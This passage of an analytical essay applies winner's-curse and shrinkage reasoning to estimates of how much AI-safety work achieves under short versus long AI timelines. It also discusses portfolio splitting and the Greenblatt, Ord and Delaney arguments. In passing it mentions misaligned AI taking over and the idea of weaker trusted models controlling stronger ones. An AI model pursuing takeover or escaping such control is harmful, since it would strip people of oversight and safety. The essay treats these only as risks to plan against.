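The corrected total has a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%. A parametric bootstrap gave 11.1%. Nobody has checked either total directly. That would have required keeping some users on the original prompt for all eight rounds, and the company's policy is not to leave users on a prompt it believes is worse. Retention across the whole app rose by 13.7% over the same period, but Zhu and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation, because the app was changing in other ways too.

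The total also depends on a spread estimated from only 19 candidates. If the true spread were zero and the average gain were still 1.02%, the compounded gain would be about 7%. If the spread were twice the estimate, it would be about 20%. So the evidence that 29.4% is too high is much stronger than the evidence that 13.2% is right.

### Predicting the winner's value and choosing the right winner

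Whether a correction is worth making depends on what it is for. *Valuing Winners* points out that people use "winner's curse" for different quantities:

- The selective winner's curse is the winning estimate minus the true value of the chosen option. Smith and Winkler call this disappointment.
- The global winner's curse is the winning estimate minus the true value of the best option.
- Regret is the true value of the best option minus the true value of the chosen one.

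The selective curse always equals the global curse plus regret. The selective curse matters to a funder who wants to know what a grant will achieve, but someone who only has to choose a scenario should care about regret.

The study simulated experiments with two treatments and 20 to 100 participants, repeating each case 20,000 times. If the treatments are equally good and each has 50 participants, its formula for the bias predicts that the winner's average will be about 0.08 standard deviations too high, where the standard deviation measures how much individual participants differ. The winner then seems 0.16 standard deviations better than the loser on average. Noise alone can therefore produce most of the 0.2 difference that researchers conventionally call a small effect.

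In this case a correction helped, and cross-fitting, which uses separate parts of the data to choose the winner and to estimate its value, removed the most bias. When the treatments truly differed by 0.8 standard deviations or more, the uncorrected estimate was best, because it had little bias and the corrections added noise.

No correction helped people choose the better treatment, whatever the size of the gap between treatments, and splitting the data made their choices worse. With 50 participants per treatment and a true gap of 0.2 standard deviations, the paper's formula gives a 16% chance of choosing the worse treatment. Choosing with only half of the data raises that chance to 24%.

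The researchers then simulated tests like those on Optimizely, a platform companies use to test versions of their web pages. In the simulation, 82% of the versions had no effect, and each test divided 5,700 visitors among two to ten versions. Cross-fitting again removed the most bias when there were few versions, while Bayesian shrinkage and the bootstrap became more competitive as the number grew. Choosing the version with the highest raw estimate had the lowest regret throughout. Because the researchers generated the true values themselves, the results show which methods work when the noise behaves as they assumed, but not how far the versions chosen by Optimizely's real customers fell short of their estimates.

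For leverage, the result about choosing applies only to scenarios that are equally likely and have equally noisy estimates, like the treatments in the simulations. Otherwise, shrinkage can change the ranking.

### Errors that a second estimate repeats

Repeated measurement averages out random noise, but it may not remove errors in the model behind an estimate, and those errors are probably the more serious problem for estimates of leverage.

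Agencies that resettle refugees assign each person to a city. Two research groups proposed using past employment records to predict where each refugee was most likely to find work, and estimated that assigning refugees based on these predictions would raise employment by 22–75%. They could not observe how a refugee would have done in a different city, so they used their models' predictions instead.

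Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, tested this method on simulated records of 33,000 refugees in 43 locations, designed to resemble the American data. The chance of finding work depended on the person and on the city, but no city was a better match for some people than for others. With every city full, no assignment could therefore raise the overall employment rate. Following one group's method still produced an estimated gain of around 60%.

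The estimate was so wrong because the search for the best assignment selects the highest predictions, and many of those are too high. Errors are most likely for combinations of person and city that are rare in the records, such as refugees from an uncommon country of origin in a city that took few people. A model can make several such errors and still be accurate on average.

A simpler example based on their mathematics shows how bad this can get. Suppose that a drug's benefit rises in proportion to the dose up to 99% of the maximum dose, then drops steeply to zero at the maximum. Someone tests doses spread evenly over the range and fits a straight line that starts at zero. The line is typically off by only about 6% of the peak benefit. But because it keeps rising, the maximum dose looks best, with a predicted benefit of 99.5% of the peak when the true benefit is zero. A second researcher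 who collected new data and fitted the same kind of line would get the same answer.

This is why measuring again didn't always help in the refugee simulation. Bastani and colleagues retrained their models on resampled versions of the data and used the new models to value the original assignment. The false gain was as large as before for one type of model, smaller but still large for another, and almost gone for a third. But the third type gave large errors in both directions when they changed the simulation.

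They also searched ten years of *Management Science* and found 55 papers that used data to choose a policy and then estimated the improvement it would bring. Of these, 53 relied on a model to fill in what nobody had observed, and 35 estimated the policy's value with the same model used to choose it. Only five corrected for the winner's curse.

Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation doesn't prove that matching refugees to cities fails in practice. They report that one of the groups has since responded with estimates that don't rely on a model's predictions.

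### How far the comparison with leverage holds

Leverage estimates are more like the refugee predictions than the chatbot measurements, because they are also guesses about what would happen in circumstances that nobody has observed. For example, the rule that earlier work matters more may hold well over most dates, and it gives the highest leverage to the earliest date on the list. But if AI systems fully automated AI research next month, most people would have no time to do anything useful, and their leverage might be close to zero. As with the maximum dose, the rule breaks down at the edge of the range, where its estimate is highest.

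The largest errors also tend to occur where people know least. In the chatbot tests, the two winners with the noisiest estimates turned out to be only 12% and 15% as far from the average as estimated. Among AI scenarios, people probably know least about the ones that look least like the present.

In the other fields, however, researchers can calculate the noise (σ) and the genuine spread (τ) from repeated measurements. A geneticist can work out the noise from the number of people who took part. Palmer and Pe'er's correction failed to fit when they used the wrong group sizes, which is a modest error compared with not knowing whether leverage guesses are typically off by a factor of 2 or 3. For the chatbot, Zhu and colleagues had 19 candidates with a standard error for each, whereas the DIAL multiples are three figures with no standard errors.

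A shrinkage factor from one of these fields may not apply to AI scenarios. At the chatbot's typical noise and spread, B is about 0.27, which would turn a leverage estimate of 3 into 1.35. But the chatbot candidates were all edited versions of the same prompt, so their true effects could hardly have differed much. AI scenarios may differ from one another far more, and guesses about them are also much noisier, so the ratio of spread to noise could be higher or lower than it was for the chatbot.

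Zhu and colleagues could estimate the average candidate only because they had also kept the results for the versions they rejected. People who publish leverage figures seldom list the scenarios they considered and dropped, so a reader can't tell whether the top estimate came from three candidates or thirty.

Finally, correcting for noise doesn't help if the thing being estimated has changed. When geneticists retested variants in people of a different ancestry, the variants that should have been easiest to confirm were confirmed less often than predicted, even after correction. The DIAL multiples come from a 2024 survey. Even if short timelines offered three times the leverage then, they may not now, because AI companies, governments and funders have all changed what they do.

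So these fields provide good evidence for expecting a winning scenario's leverage to be lower than its estimate. They also suggest that a rough correction can be much better than none, since Palmer and Pe'er's correction removed most of the error even with misreported group sizes. They provide very little evidence about how large the correction for leverage should be.

### Checks that leverage figures allow

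People can measure some of the errors in their estimates of leverage, even though they can't measure leverage itself. The easiest way is to estimate the same scenarios again after some months, without looking at the old figures.

Suppose someone guesses leverages of 4, 2, 1 and one half for four scenarios in January, and 2, 4, one half and 1 for the same scenarios in July. Every guess has changed by a factor of two, or 0.69 on the natural log scale. Both guesses contain noise, so the noise in a single guess is 0.69/√2 = 0.49, a typical error of a factor of 1.6. The two sets of logarithms have a correlation of 0.6, which is a rough upper limit on B. If only 60% of the variation in the guesses recurs in the second set, no more than 60% can reflect real differences between scenarios. Four scenarios are too few for a precise answer, but fifteen or twenty would give a useful one.

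The true B will usually be lower than this ceiling, because the person probably relied on the same mistaken assumptions both times. People who repeat their estimates after a week remember their old answers, and after a year they have new evidence, so some of the change is not noise. Writing down a fixed description of each scenario and the evidence in January, and using only that in July, would reduce the effect of new evidence.

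Independent estimators can catch more if they really are independent. MacAskill and Taylor agreed closely on the ratios between dates, but they worked from the same formula and the same list of obstacles. In the refugee simulation, retrained models of the same type reproduced the same false gain, so such agreement can be weak evidence. It would be better to ask people from organizations that disagree about AI to choose their own methods, and to publish every answer instead of only the median. The scatter in their answers would give a better estimate of σ than either figure discussed so far, although it would still miss any error they all made.

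The third check is to score the predictions that a leverage estimate depends on. An estimate of 3 for short timelines might assume that a new project starts to produce useful work after six months. A project that starts in October 2026 has about 15 months until the end of 2027, so it would have nine months of useful work. If such projects turn out to need a year, only three months are left. If impact is proportional to the months of useful work, the estimate should have been 1.

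Some inputs in Forethought's note would be just as easy to check. MacAskill and Taylor think the effective altruism community might keep growing by 10–25% a year. Two years of growth would add 21% to the community's resources at the lower rate and 56% at the higher rate, so people could tell the two apart long before 2035.

The AI Futures Project already does something similar with its forecasts of when AI will reach certain milestones, publishing new ones every few months and explaining why they changed. The forecasters know their old answers, so the repetition isn't blind, and the forecasts don't cover how much anyone could achieve. Someone who publishes leverage estimates could still do the same, but would need to list the predictions behind each estimate and the date by which each should come true.

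Scoring these predictions tests only part of an estimate. A person could be right about how long projects take and how fast the community grows, and still be wrong by a factor of ten about how much a month of safety work reduces the risk of takeover. The predictions behind short-timeline estimates will resolve first. As people correct those estimates, they should become less noisy than the estimates for 2035 or 2045, which a reader should then shrink more.

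## Whether the reasons for high leverage survive the correction

Someone who prepares for short timelines may have reasons to think their work achieves more if AI comes soon, and those reasons can be sound even if every published leverage multiple is wrong. But such reasons can show which scenario has more leverage without showing how much more. Whether that is enough to justify focusing on short timelines depends on how likely each scenario is.

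### What a known direction is worth

Suppose the leverage of short timelines relative to medium ones typically differs from 1 by a factor of 3, in either direction, and estimates of this ratio are typically off by a factor of 3. An estimate of 3 then shrinks to a median of 1.7, with a 24% chance that short timelines actually have less leverage. If a reason rules out that possibility, the median rises to 2.2. With that reason but no estimate, the median would be 2.1, which is still higher than the 1.7 from the estimate alone.

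The ratio of 2.1 depends on the assumed spread, though. If scenarios typically differ by a factor of only 1.5, knowing the direction gives a ratio of 1.3.

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, argues in *Broad timelines* (2026) that experts disagree so much about when transformative AI will arrive that people should plan for a wide range of dates. The term here means roughly AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. Ord sees about a 1 in 5 chance that it arrives within five years, and his median date is 2038. In a comment on the essay, Greenblatt agreed with many of its points but thought most people should focus on short timelines. He put the chance of fully automated AI research at perhaps 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five.

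If "short" means within five years, Greenblatt's probabilities require a leverage ratio only slightly above 1, so he only needs to know reliably that short timelines have higher leverage. Ord's probabilities require a ratio above 80/20 = 4. That threshold is probably too strict, because it treats everything after five years as one scenario, and a plan for 2033 may be useless in 2060. Greenblatt and Ord also use different milestones. Still, two people who accept the same reasons for high leverage can reach opposite decisions because they disagree about dates.

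### Neglectedness

The most common reason for prioritizing short-timeline scenarios is that few people are working on them. Cotton-Barratt (2015) made an early version of this argument in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. Work on these risks has diminishing returns, and more people will probably work on them in the future, so work done now achieves more. He suggested that people may be underinvesting in scenarios where AI comes soon, even though he considered them relatively unlikely, because nobody will have time to address them later.

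If the field keeps growing and returns diminish, someone doing hands-on research achieves more by working earlier, but how much more depends on how fast the field grows and how quickly returns diminish. If the field grows at the effective altruism community's historical rates, it will be 2.1 to 6.0 times as large in 2035 as in 2027. If each doubling of the field adds the same benefit, one extra researcher then achieves 2.1 to 6.0 times as much in 2027 as in 2035. If the total benefit grows with the square root of the field's size, the ratio is 1.5 to 2.4.

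Growth is also one of the main reasons to favor longer timelines. As Forethought points out, people can invest money, and researchers can train other researchers. If a funder's investments grow as fast as the field, the funder supplies the same share of it in 2035 as in 2027. If each doubling also adds the same benefit, the advantage of short timelines disappears. The same is true of someone who recruits people who go on to recruit others.

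It also isn't clear which timelines get too little attention now. Ord thinks governments do too little to prepare for early AI, but that people already working on AI risk hedge strongly against it and may even be betting on it. A reader replied that researchers working on problems other than alignment often assume long timelines and rarely ask how those problems could be solved on short ones. Delaney suggests measuring how much of the safety community's effort goes to each timeline, which would help settle this.

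### Ease of targeting

Greenblatt also thinks that people can target their work better if timelines are short, because less will have changed. Ord writes that by 2035 the United States would be in the presidential term after next, other companies might lead AI, and export controls might have helped China build a stronger chip industry. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, didn't exist nine years before he wrote.

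The size of this advantage depends on the plan. Suppose a safety technique is useful only if the current leading companies are still ahead, and there is a 90% chance of that in 2027 and a 45% chance in 2035. The technique then has twice as much leverage in 2027 as in 2035. A program that trains researchers depends much less on who is ahead, so considering only this reason, its leverage is about the same in both years.

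For some work, leverage is higher on longer timelines. Delaney notes that anyone who thinks the current US administration is unusually unlikely to listen to arguments for AI regulation has a reason to plan for longer timelines. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord says that mass unemployment could make slowing AI a vote-winner, which would make options available that seem unavailable today.

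### Higher risk

Greenblatt thinks that short timelines are riskier and that riskier worlds offer more leverage for most interventions, though he says this depends on his views about the level of risk and about which interventions are best. Delaney explains why the level of risk matters. If the overall risk is low, most of it probably lies in unusually short timelines, so people who want to prevent a catastrophe should focus there. If the risk is very high, humanity probably survives mostly in worlds with long timelines, and work may do more good in those.

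If the same effort shifts the odds of takeover by the same small percentage in any scenario, the change in the probability of takeover is proportional to p × (1 − p), as in the earlier formula. For trajectory work, leverage is proportional to the chance of avoiding takeover, 1 − p.

| Takeover risk, short timelines | Takeover risk, long timelines | Takeover work: leverage in short ÷ long | Trajectory work: leverage in short ÷ long |
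|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 3.4 | 0.84 |
| 70% | 30% | 1.0 | 0.43 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The claim that short timelines are riskier always favors longer timelines for trajectory work, but for takeover work it could favor either short or longer timelines, depending on how risky each scenario is.

The claim itself is likely but uncertain. MacAskill and Taylor think that faster progress leaves people less time to react and less chance to use weaker, trusted models to control stronger ones. But they note that today's AI systems may be unusually safe because they learn from human text first, and these systems are most likely to matter if timelines are short.

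### Thinking concretely

Greenblatt's last reason is that people working on short timelines can think in "near mode", concretely and about things close at hand, which he expects to reduce some biases. Ord agrees that such work is more concrete.

The near-mode advantage comes from how people work, so someone preparing for 2040 can get some of it by setting a goal for the next six months. Even if near mode makes people 30% more productive, that factor of 1.3 is far smaller than the 2.5 that a 20% scenario needs to outrank a 50% one.

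### What more time would allow

MacAskill and Taylor agree that short timelines are more neglected and riskier, but think that people who consider only these points miss major considerations on the other side.

More time makes it easier to spend money well. If timelines are short, skilled people are probably the main shortage. A slower transition might include a period when AI systems are as capable as human researchers and still under control. Projects could then use money to hire as many of these systems as they need.

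Understanding will also improve, since by 2035 or 2045 people will have had another 8 to 18 years of science and philosophy. Researchers began analyzing some threats in depth only in the last few years, including the threat of a small group using AI to seize power.

But the best opportunities may be gone by then, and the AI safety community would probably have less influence over a government project or a Chinese one than over the companies that lead now, which it is close to.

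None of these reasons is quantified, but they explain why MacAskill and Taylor give different advice to researchers who are ready now, to funders and to people doing trajectory work. The objection of this kind that Greenblatt finds most persuasive is that much of the work should aim at a better future, and that such work has more leverage if timelines are long. He currently disagrees with both parts, but says he is very uncertain.

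### Adding the reasons together

Each reason multiplies leverage by some factor, so on a logarithmic scale the reasons add up. Delaney lists four for acting on shorter timelines and five for acting on longer ones. If someone guesses the size of all nine, and each guess is independently off by a factor of 1.5, the combined ratio is typically off by a factor of 1.5³ ≈ 3.4, because independent errors on the logarithmic scale grow with the square root of their number. Estimating leverage from the reasons therefore produces errors about as large as those this analysis has assumed for published multiples.

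When plausible reasons favor both sides and nobody can say which are stronger, the best guess is a ratio near 1, though the true ratio could still be 3 or one third.

The case is stronger for someone who can start takeover research today and thinks the overall risk is low, because all four of Greenblatt's reasons then favor short timelines. If they multiply leverage by 2, 1.5, 1.2 and 1.1, the combined factor is about 4. At a B of 0.5 it shrinks to 2, which still favors short timelines and is enough for someone with Greenblatt's probabilities, but not for someone who needs 2.5.

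Delaney thinks the reasons for shorter timelines seem a bit stronger overall, and suggests focusing on perhaps "30th percentile timelines", the date by which a person thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. Shifting the focus from the median to the 30th percentile implies a large leverage ratio. If people divide their effort in proportion to score, half of it goes to dates before the 30th percentile, and leverage falls by a constant factor from each percentile to the next, then the earlier half of the distribution must have about 2.5 times the leverage of the later half.

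If Delaney's 30th percentile is a raw guess and B is 0.5, the middle of the effort should move to the 39th percentile. This changes the target from early 2029 to early 2030 on Greenblatt's probabilities, and from about 2033 to about 2035 on Ord's. Delaney may already have allowed for the uncertainty, in which case the 30th percentile should stand. He calls the exercise very simplistic.

### When the list of reasons is itself selected

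People who already favor a scenario tend to look for reasons to prepare for it. Suppose ten considerations are each equally likely to favor short or long timelines. An advocate who lists only the ones that favor short timelines will find at least four 83% of the time. Four reasons on one side are therefore weak evidence if nobody knows what the advocate left out.

If the advocate had instead named four considerations before working out which way each one pointed, all four would favor short timelines only 6% of the time. This test is practical because people can write down the questions first (how many others will be working on this, how high is the risk, how long does the work take) and answer them afterwards. Delaney's list is better evidence than a one-sided list because it includes reasons on both sides.

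The advocate's reasons can also overlap. Ease of targeting and concrete thinking both come from the date being close, so they shouldn't count as two independent pieces of evidence.

Even an honest list of reasons can leave out an important one. MacAskill and Taylor became less sure that longer timelines lead to a better future, partly because they realized they hadn't appreciated how much a greater chance of Chinese dominance would matter.

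### Work that pays off in the other scenario

Greenblatt's strongest argument may be one that doesn't need a leverage ratio. He expects work aimed at short timelines to be fairly useful if timelines turn out long, and work aimed at long timelines to be less useful if they turn out short. MacAskill and Taylor partly agree, since research for short timelines builds a community that can later work on other problems.

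The single-scenario score leaves this out, because it counts only what a strategy achieves in the scenario it targets. Suppose short timelines have a probability of 20% and long timelines 50%. Work aimed at long timelines has a leverage of 1 there, and work aimed at short timelines has a leverage of r there. Let t be the share of the long-timelines payoff that short-timelines work still achieves, and u the share of the short-timelines payoff that long-timelines work still achieves. The expected values are

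aim at short: 0.2 × r + 0.5 × t

aim at long: 0.2 × r × u + 0.5.

Aiming at short timelines is better if

r > 2.5 × (1 − t) / (1 − u).

| Short-timelines work keeps (t) | Long-timelines work keeps (u) | Leverage ratio that short timelines need |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 20% | 1.6 |
| 70% | 20% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 50% | 4.0 |
| −20% | 20% | 3.8 |

If transfer is equally good in both directions, it does not affect which timelines take priority. If it is as lopsided as in the fourth row, short timelines take priority even if they have slightly less leverage than long ones.

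The shares are guesses too, but they are easier to make than leverage estimates, because one can ask whether a paper or contact would still be useful in 2040. They also have a ceiling, since work rarely achieves more in a scenario it wasn't designed for than in the one it was designed for. The result is still sensitive to them. If the 70% in the fourth row were 55%, the ratio needed would be 1.4, and if it were 85%, the ratio would be 0.5.

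The last row covers work that does harm if timelines are long. Ord warns against saying things that would discredit people worried about AI if the predicted years pass quietly, and against compromising one's values to please whoever currently runs the companies and governments. Greenblatt thinks such harm is usually small.

### Switching later

Delaney makes the related argument that people can switch from short to long timelines more easily than from long to short. If AI hasn't arrived by 2029, everyone will know that the shortest timelines were wrong, and there will be time to make a new plan. Someone who has prepared for 2045 may get no such notice that their timeline was too long. Ord thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to clear up until events are upon us.

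Being able to switch raises t by an amount that depends on the kind of work. Suppose AI research becomes fully automated ten years from now, and someone spends the first two years on work aimed at short timelines before switching.

- If impact is proportional to time worked, they still achieve 80% of what they would have achieved by starting at once.
- If they are building a movement that grows by 25% a year, starting two years late leaves it at 64% of the size it would have reached.
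- If the project takes ten years and is useless until it is finished, they achieve nothing.

With u at 20%, short timelines need a leverage ratio of 0.6 in the first case, 1.1 in the second and 3.1 in the third. Delaney names community building as an exception to his argument, and MacAskill and Taylor also say that putting off all long-timelines work has drawbacks. Ord compares the problem to that of a town near a volcano that might erupt within a year or after ten. The town needs an evacuation plan now, but if it does nothing else, it wastes years it could have spent building earthworks to divert the lava.

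The argument from switching also depends on people actually switching, which they can put off indefinitely. In 2029 there will be a new scenario in which AI arrives two years later, and the same argument will favor preparing for that one. Someone who accepts it every time will reach 2040 without having started any slow project.

For slow projects, the chance of finishing too late is often a smaller problem than it seems. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, so his 1 in 5 chance of AI arriving first leaves it with 80% of its value. On other views of when AI will arrive, a five-year project might lose as much as half its value, but he argues this doesn't matter if the project would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact.

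That factor of 10 is also a leverage estimate, and people are most likely to claim it for the project they like best. At a B of 0.5 it shrinks to 3.2. This is more than the factor of 2 needed to make up for losing half the value, so Ord's argument holds after the correction unless B is below 0.3. Ord guesses that if a person's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time once they allow for AI timelines.

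### Noisier estimates for later dates

The world of 2045 is hard to predict, which also makes it harder to estimate what anyone could achieve then. Ord calls the general problem "nearsightedness" in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. Leverage in a scenario is an average over all the ways the scenario could go, and a scenario set in 2045 could go in many more ways than one set sooner. This adds noise to the estimates without necessarily making the true averages differ more, so estimates for later dates should probably shrink more.

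Suppose the genuine spread is a factor of 3, and estimates are typically off by a factor of 2 for short timelines and 5 for long ones. The shrinkage factors are then 0.72 and 0.32. If someone doing trajectory work estimates a leverage of 2 for short timelines and 3 for long ones, the adjusted medians are 1.6 and 1.4, so short timelines now look better. The expected leverages, which also count the small chance of very large values, are 1.9 and 2.1. By that measure long timelines still have more leverage, but only 1.1 times as much, down from 1.5 times before the adjustment.

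Greenblatt and Delaney cite predictability as a reason to favor short timelines, but the extra noise in estimates for long timelines can raise their corrected leverage if those estimates are low. With a B of 0.32, the DIAL multiple for the period after 2036 rises from one third to 0.71. With a B of 0.72, the multiple for the period before 2029 falls from 3 to 2.2. The ratio between the two falls from 9 to about 3. If the middle periods keep their multiple of 1, the share of the period after 2036 doubles from 13% to 27%, while the share of the period before 2029 falls from 44% to 31%.

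There is little evidence that later estimates are noisier. MacAskill and Taylor disagree less about the value of the 2045 future than about the 2027 one, although that may only reflect their shared assumptions.

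## Dividing effort instead of backing the top scenario

The ranking rule puts all effort into the scenario with the highest score. A funder or a large organization can instead divide its effort equally or in proportion to the scores, as tlevin's DIAL distribution does. Dividing effort limits the damage from bad leverage estimates, but only when each extra unit of effort in a scenario achieves less than the one before.

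### What a funder expects and what they get

Suppose two scenarios are equally likely and both have a true leverage of 1, but a funder estimates 3 for the first and 1/3 for the second. The first then scores nine times as high as the second. Assume for now that impact is proportional to effort.

| Rule | Split | Average leverage the funder expects | Average leverage the funder gets |
|---|---|---|---|
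| Everything on the top score | 100/0 | 3 | 1 |
| Proportional to score | 90/10 | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1/3 = 2.73 | 1 |
| Equal split | 50/50 | 1.67 | 1 |

The funder always gets 1, because a dollar achieves the same in either scenario. Proportional division barely lowers the funder's expectations, since the overestimate of 3 both leads the funder to put 90% of the money into that scenario and inflates what that money seems to achieve. Most of the error remains, but the funder may not notice the optimizer's curse because a plan that includes both scenarios looks more cautious.

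The error in the equal split's 1.67 comes only from averaging plain multiples, not from selection, because the estimates had no influence on the split. If the funder averages logarithms instead, the expected leverage is 3 for backing the top score, 2.4 for proportional division and exactly 1 for the equal split.

### Where the saving comes from

Now suppose that returns diminish, and that impact in a scenario is its leverage multiplied by the square root of the effort. Four times the effort then achieves twice as much. With a total effort of 1, the three rules achieve:

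- everything on the top score: √1 = 1
- proportional to score: √0.9 + √0.1 = 1.26
- equal split: √0.5 + √0.5 = 1.41

The equal split is the best possible division here. Backing the top score achieves 71% as much, and proportional division 89%.

The funder's estimates are as wrong as before, so all of the improvement comes from diminishing returns. When 90% of the money is in one scenario, an extra dollar in the other achieves √(0.9/0.1) = 3 times as much as it would in the first. Moving money toward the neglected scenario helps, whereas it made no difference when impact was proportional to spending.

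These estimates are unusually far apart. If guesses are typically off by a factor of 3, two equal scenarios will look at least this different only about 16% of the time. Dividing effort proportionally achieves about 95% of the attainable impact on average over all draws, while backing only the top-scoring scenario achieves 71% in every draw.

An equal split is not always best, because the scenarios may differ in their true leverage. The next table keeps the estimates at 3 and one third but changes the true values.

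| Rule | True leverage is 1 and 1 | True leverage is 1.7 and 0.58 | True leverage is 3 and 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the top score | 71% | 95% | 99% |
| Proportional to score | 89% | 100% | 98% |
| Equal split | 100% | 89% | 78% |

Proportional division is never far from the best result in these three cases. It is exactly right in the middle column, where the true values equal the estimates shrunk with a B of 0.5. With square-root returns, the best split is proportional to the square of each score. A B of 0.5 takes the square root of each leverage estimate, and squaring the result gives back the original estimate. So when scenarios are equally likely, dividing in proportion to raw scores gives the same split as shrinking halfway and then choosing the best split.

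The best way to divide effort depends on how fast returns diminish. If each doubling of effort adds the same benefit, the best split is proportional to the scenarios' scores, so a funder who splits effort in proportion to raw estimates has not corrected for noise. If returns don't diminish, the best plan is to put everything into the scenario with the highest score.

The earlier example of a 50% and a 20% scenario with equal true leverage gives a similar result. With guesses off by a factor of 3 and square-root returns, backing the top-scoring scenario achieves 77% of the attainable impact on average, compared with 93% for dividing effort in proportion to the scores and 92% for splitting it equally. Dividing effort in proportion to probability alone would achieve 98%, but only because the scenarios have the same leverage.

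### Equal splits in finance

Investors face a related problem when they divide money among assets using noisy estimates of future returns. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared an equal split with 14 models that try to calculate the best portfolio. Across seven datasets, no model was consistently better than the equal split, because errors in the estimates outweighed the gains from optimization. Gelmini (2024) replicated the study and found that changing the amount of past data the models use or the holding period was not enough to beat the equal split systematically.

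Noguer i Alonso (2026) shows in *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* that an equal split is exactly optimal for an investor whose beliefs would stay the same if any two assets swapped names. Real assets almost never meet this condition exactly, but small departures from it cause little loss, because the loss grows with the square of the departure. The same is true when effort has square-root returns. If one of two equally likely scenarios has 1.29 times the leverage of the other, as in Taylor's values for the 2035 and 2027 futures, an equal split loses less than 1% of the attainable impact. At a ratio of 3, it loses 11%.

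People can also mix the two approaches. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, combined 13 forecasts of US stock returns using a blend of equal weights and estimated optimal weights. They estimated the optimal weights on one period and chose the blend by testing it on a later one. For forecasts one month ahead, the best blend was close to equal weights, and it had some predictive power even when neither set of weights had any alone. At horizons of one to two years, the best blend moved toward the estimated optimal weights, and versions of those weights did best. The blend's advantage shrank when they extended the data through 2024.

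For AI, this suggests relying less on leverage estimates when they are mostly noise. But investors also split their money to reduce risk, and it isn't clear that people trying to help others should care about risk in the same way. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, argues that they should reject risk aversion and maximize expected welfare, which in simple cases means giving to only one charity. On this view, a funder needs diminishing returns to justify splitting money.

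### Ord's case for a portfolio

In *Broad timelines*, Ord illustrates his advice to plan for a wide range of dates with Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecast implies a 28% chance that this happens in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Planning only for the next term because it is the most likely would leave no hedge against early AI and no way to benefit if AI comes late.

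As a rough illustration, if impact grew with the square root of effort, the four periods had equal leverage, and work for one were useless in the others, preparing only for the next term would achieve 67% of the attainable impact. Dividing effort in proportion to the four probabilities would achieve 99%, and an equal split 95%. Work that helps in several periods would narrow these gaps.

Ord recommends hedging against early AI by giving it somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify. He thinks people who already work on AI risk do this, and that they probably underrate projects that take five years or more to pay off. One such project is a new book, which he had thought there wasn't time for after writing *The Precipice*. The book would keep 80% of its expected value under his estimates of when AI will arrive, but someone who prepares only for short timelines would still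 drop it entirely.

Ord's recommendation is mainly about what the community does as a whole. He asks funders, career advisors and movement builders to think about the shape of the entire portfolio. Similarly, a commenter under *Whether you have a 5-10 year timeline or a 15-20 year timeline* has fairly short timelines but wants funders to hedge for long ones, for example by paying for AI safety work in China.

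People have also made the portfolio argument about research methods. The Future of Life Institute's *Portfolio approach to AI safety research* (2017) holds that a line of research is worthwhile if it helps cover the reasonable assumptions about how advanced AI will work. It gives the example of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose work was controversial but relied on a combination of assumptions that other groups weren't exploring. Building such a portfolio doesn't require precise leverage estimates, but someone still has to decide which assumptions are reasonable.

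### Why one person may still specialize

One person's work is usually too small to lower the returns in a scenario by much. Suppose two scenarios are equally likely and have equal leverage, and 900 researchers are preparing for one and 100 for the other. With square-root returns, another researcher adds about three times as much by joining the group of 100 as by joining the group of 900. Joining the smaller group lowers what the next newcomer could add there by only about 0.5%, so the researcher has no reason to divide their own time.

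*On not diversifying charity* makes the same point about money. A small donation hardly changes what the next dollar achieves, so the donor should give everything to the charity where a dollar does the most good. Giving What We Can's *Should you only donate to one charity* adds that diversification is needed across the charity sector as a whole, not within each person's donations. A donor can help by giving everything to whichever charity is most underfunded. *Philanthropic diversification* notes that splitting makes more sense for a large funder, or for a gift that is large compared with the charity's budget.

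The argument for specializing is weaker when many people make the same choice at once. One participant in *Dialogue on donation splitting* imagines 1,000 donors with $1,000 each, who all agree that charity A is better than charity B for the next dollar. A's returns diminish after a few hundred thousand dollars, so the best division of the million is $700,000 to A and $300,000 to B. If every donor reasons as an individual, A gets the whole million. Each donor could instead give $700 to A and $300 to B, or the donors could track the running total and give to whichever charity is better at the time.

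The other participant objected that a donor who expects A to get too much should give everything to B. But if the other donors think the same way, A will end up with too little. The participants agreed that the case for splitting depends on how correlated donors' judgments are. The one who favored splitting came to see the correlation as a small-to-medium problem rather than a medium-to-large one. The other moved the opposite way, deciding that the correlation didn't have to be very high for more splitting to make sense. A commenter pointed out that donors can respond to one another during the year, once charities report how much they have received.

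People choosing which AI scenario to work on have less information than these donors. Ord says it is hard to know the community's full portfolio, and someone who has spent three years preparing for the wrong scenario can't correct the mistake as easily as a donor can. People choosing scenarios may also make highly correlated judgments if they rely on the same few published leverage figures.

People who can't split a career could choose a scenario at random. If 1,000 people each have a 70% chance of preparing for scenario A, the number who do will usually be within 30 of 700. They would need some agreement on the 70%, which depends on the same uncertain leverage estimates. Without it, an individual can still look for the scenario with the fewest people preparing for it relative to its probability.

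A person who specializes in the scenario they rank highest faces the full optimizer's curse. But if different people make independent mistakes, the community may still end up with a reasonable portfolio, even though most of its members overestimated the leverage of the scenario they chose.

### Choosing with one estimate and valuing with another

Whichever rule people follow, they can avoid the optimizer's curse when they estimate what their plan will achieve by choosing with one estimate, A, and valuing the choice with an independent estimate, B, as the two teams did in the earlier example of interventions. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that if B is unbiased for every scenario, it is also unbiased for whichever one is chosen using A.

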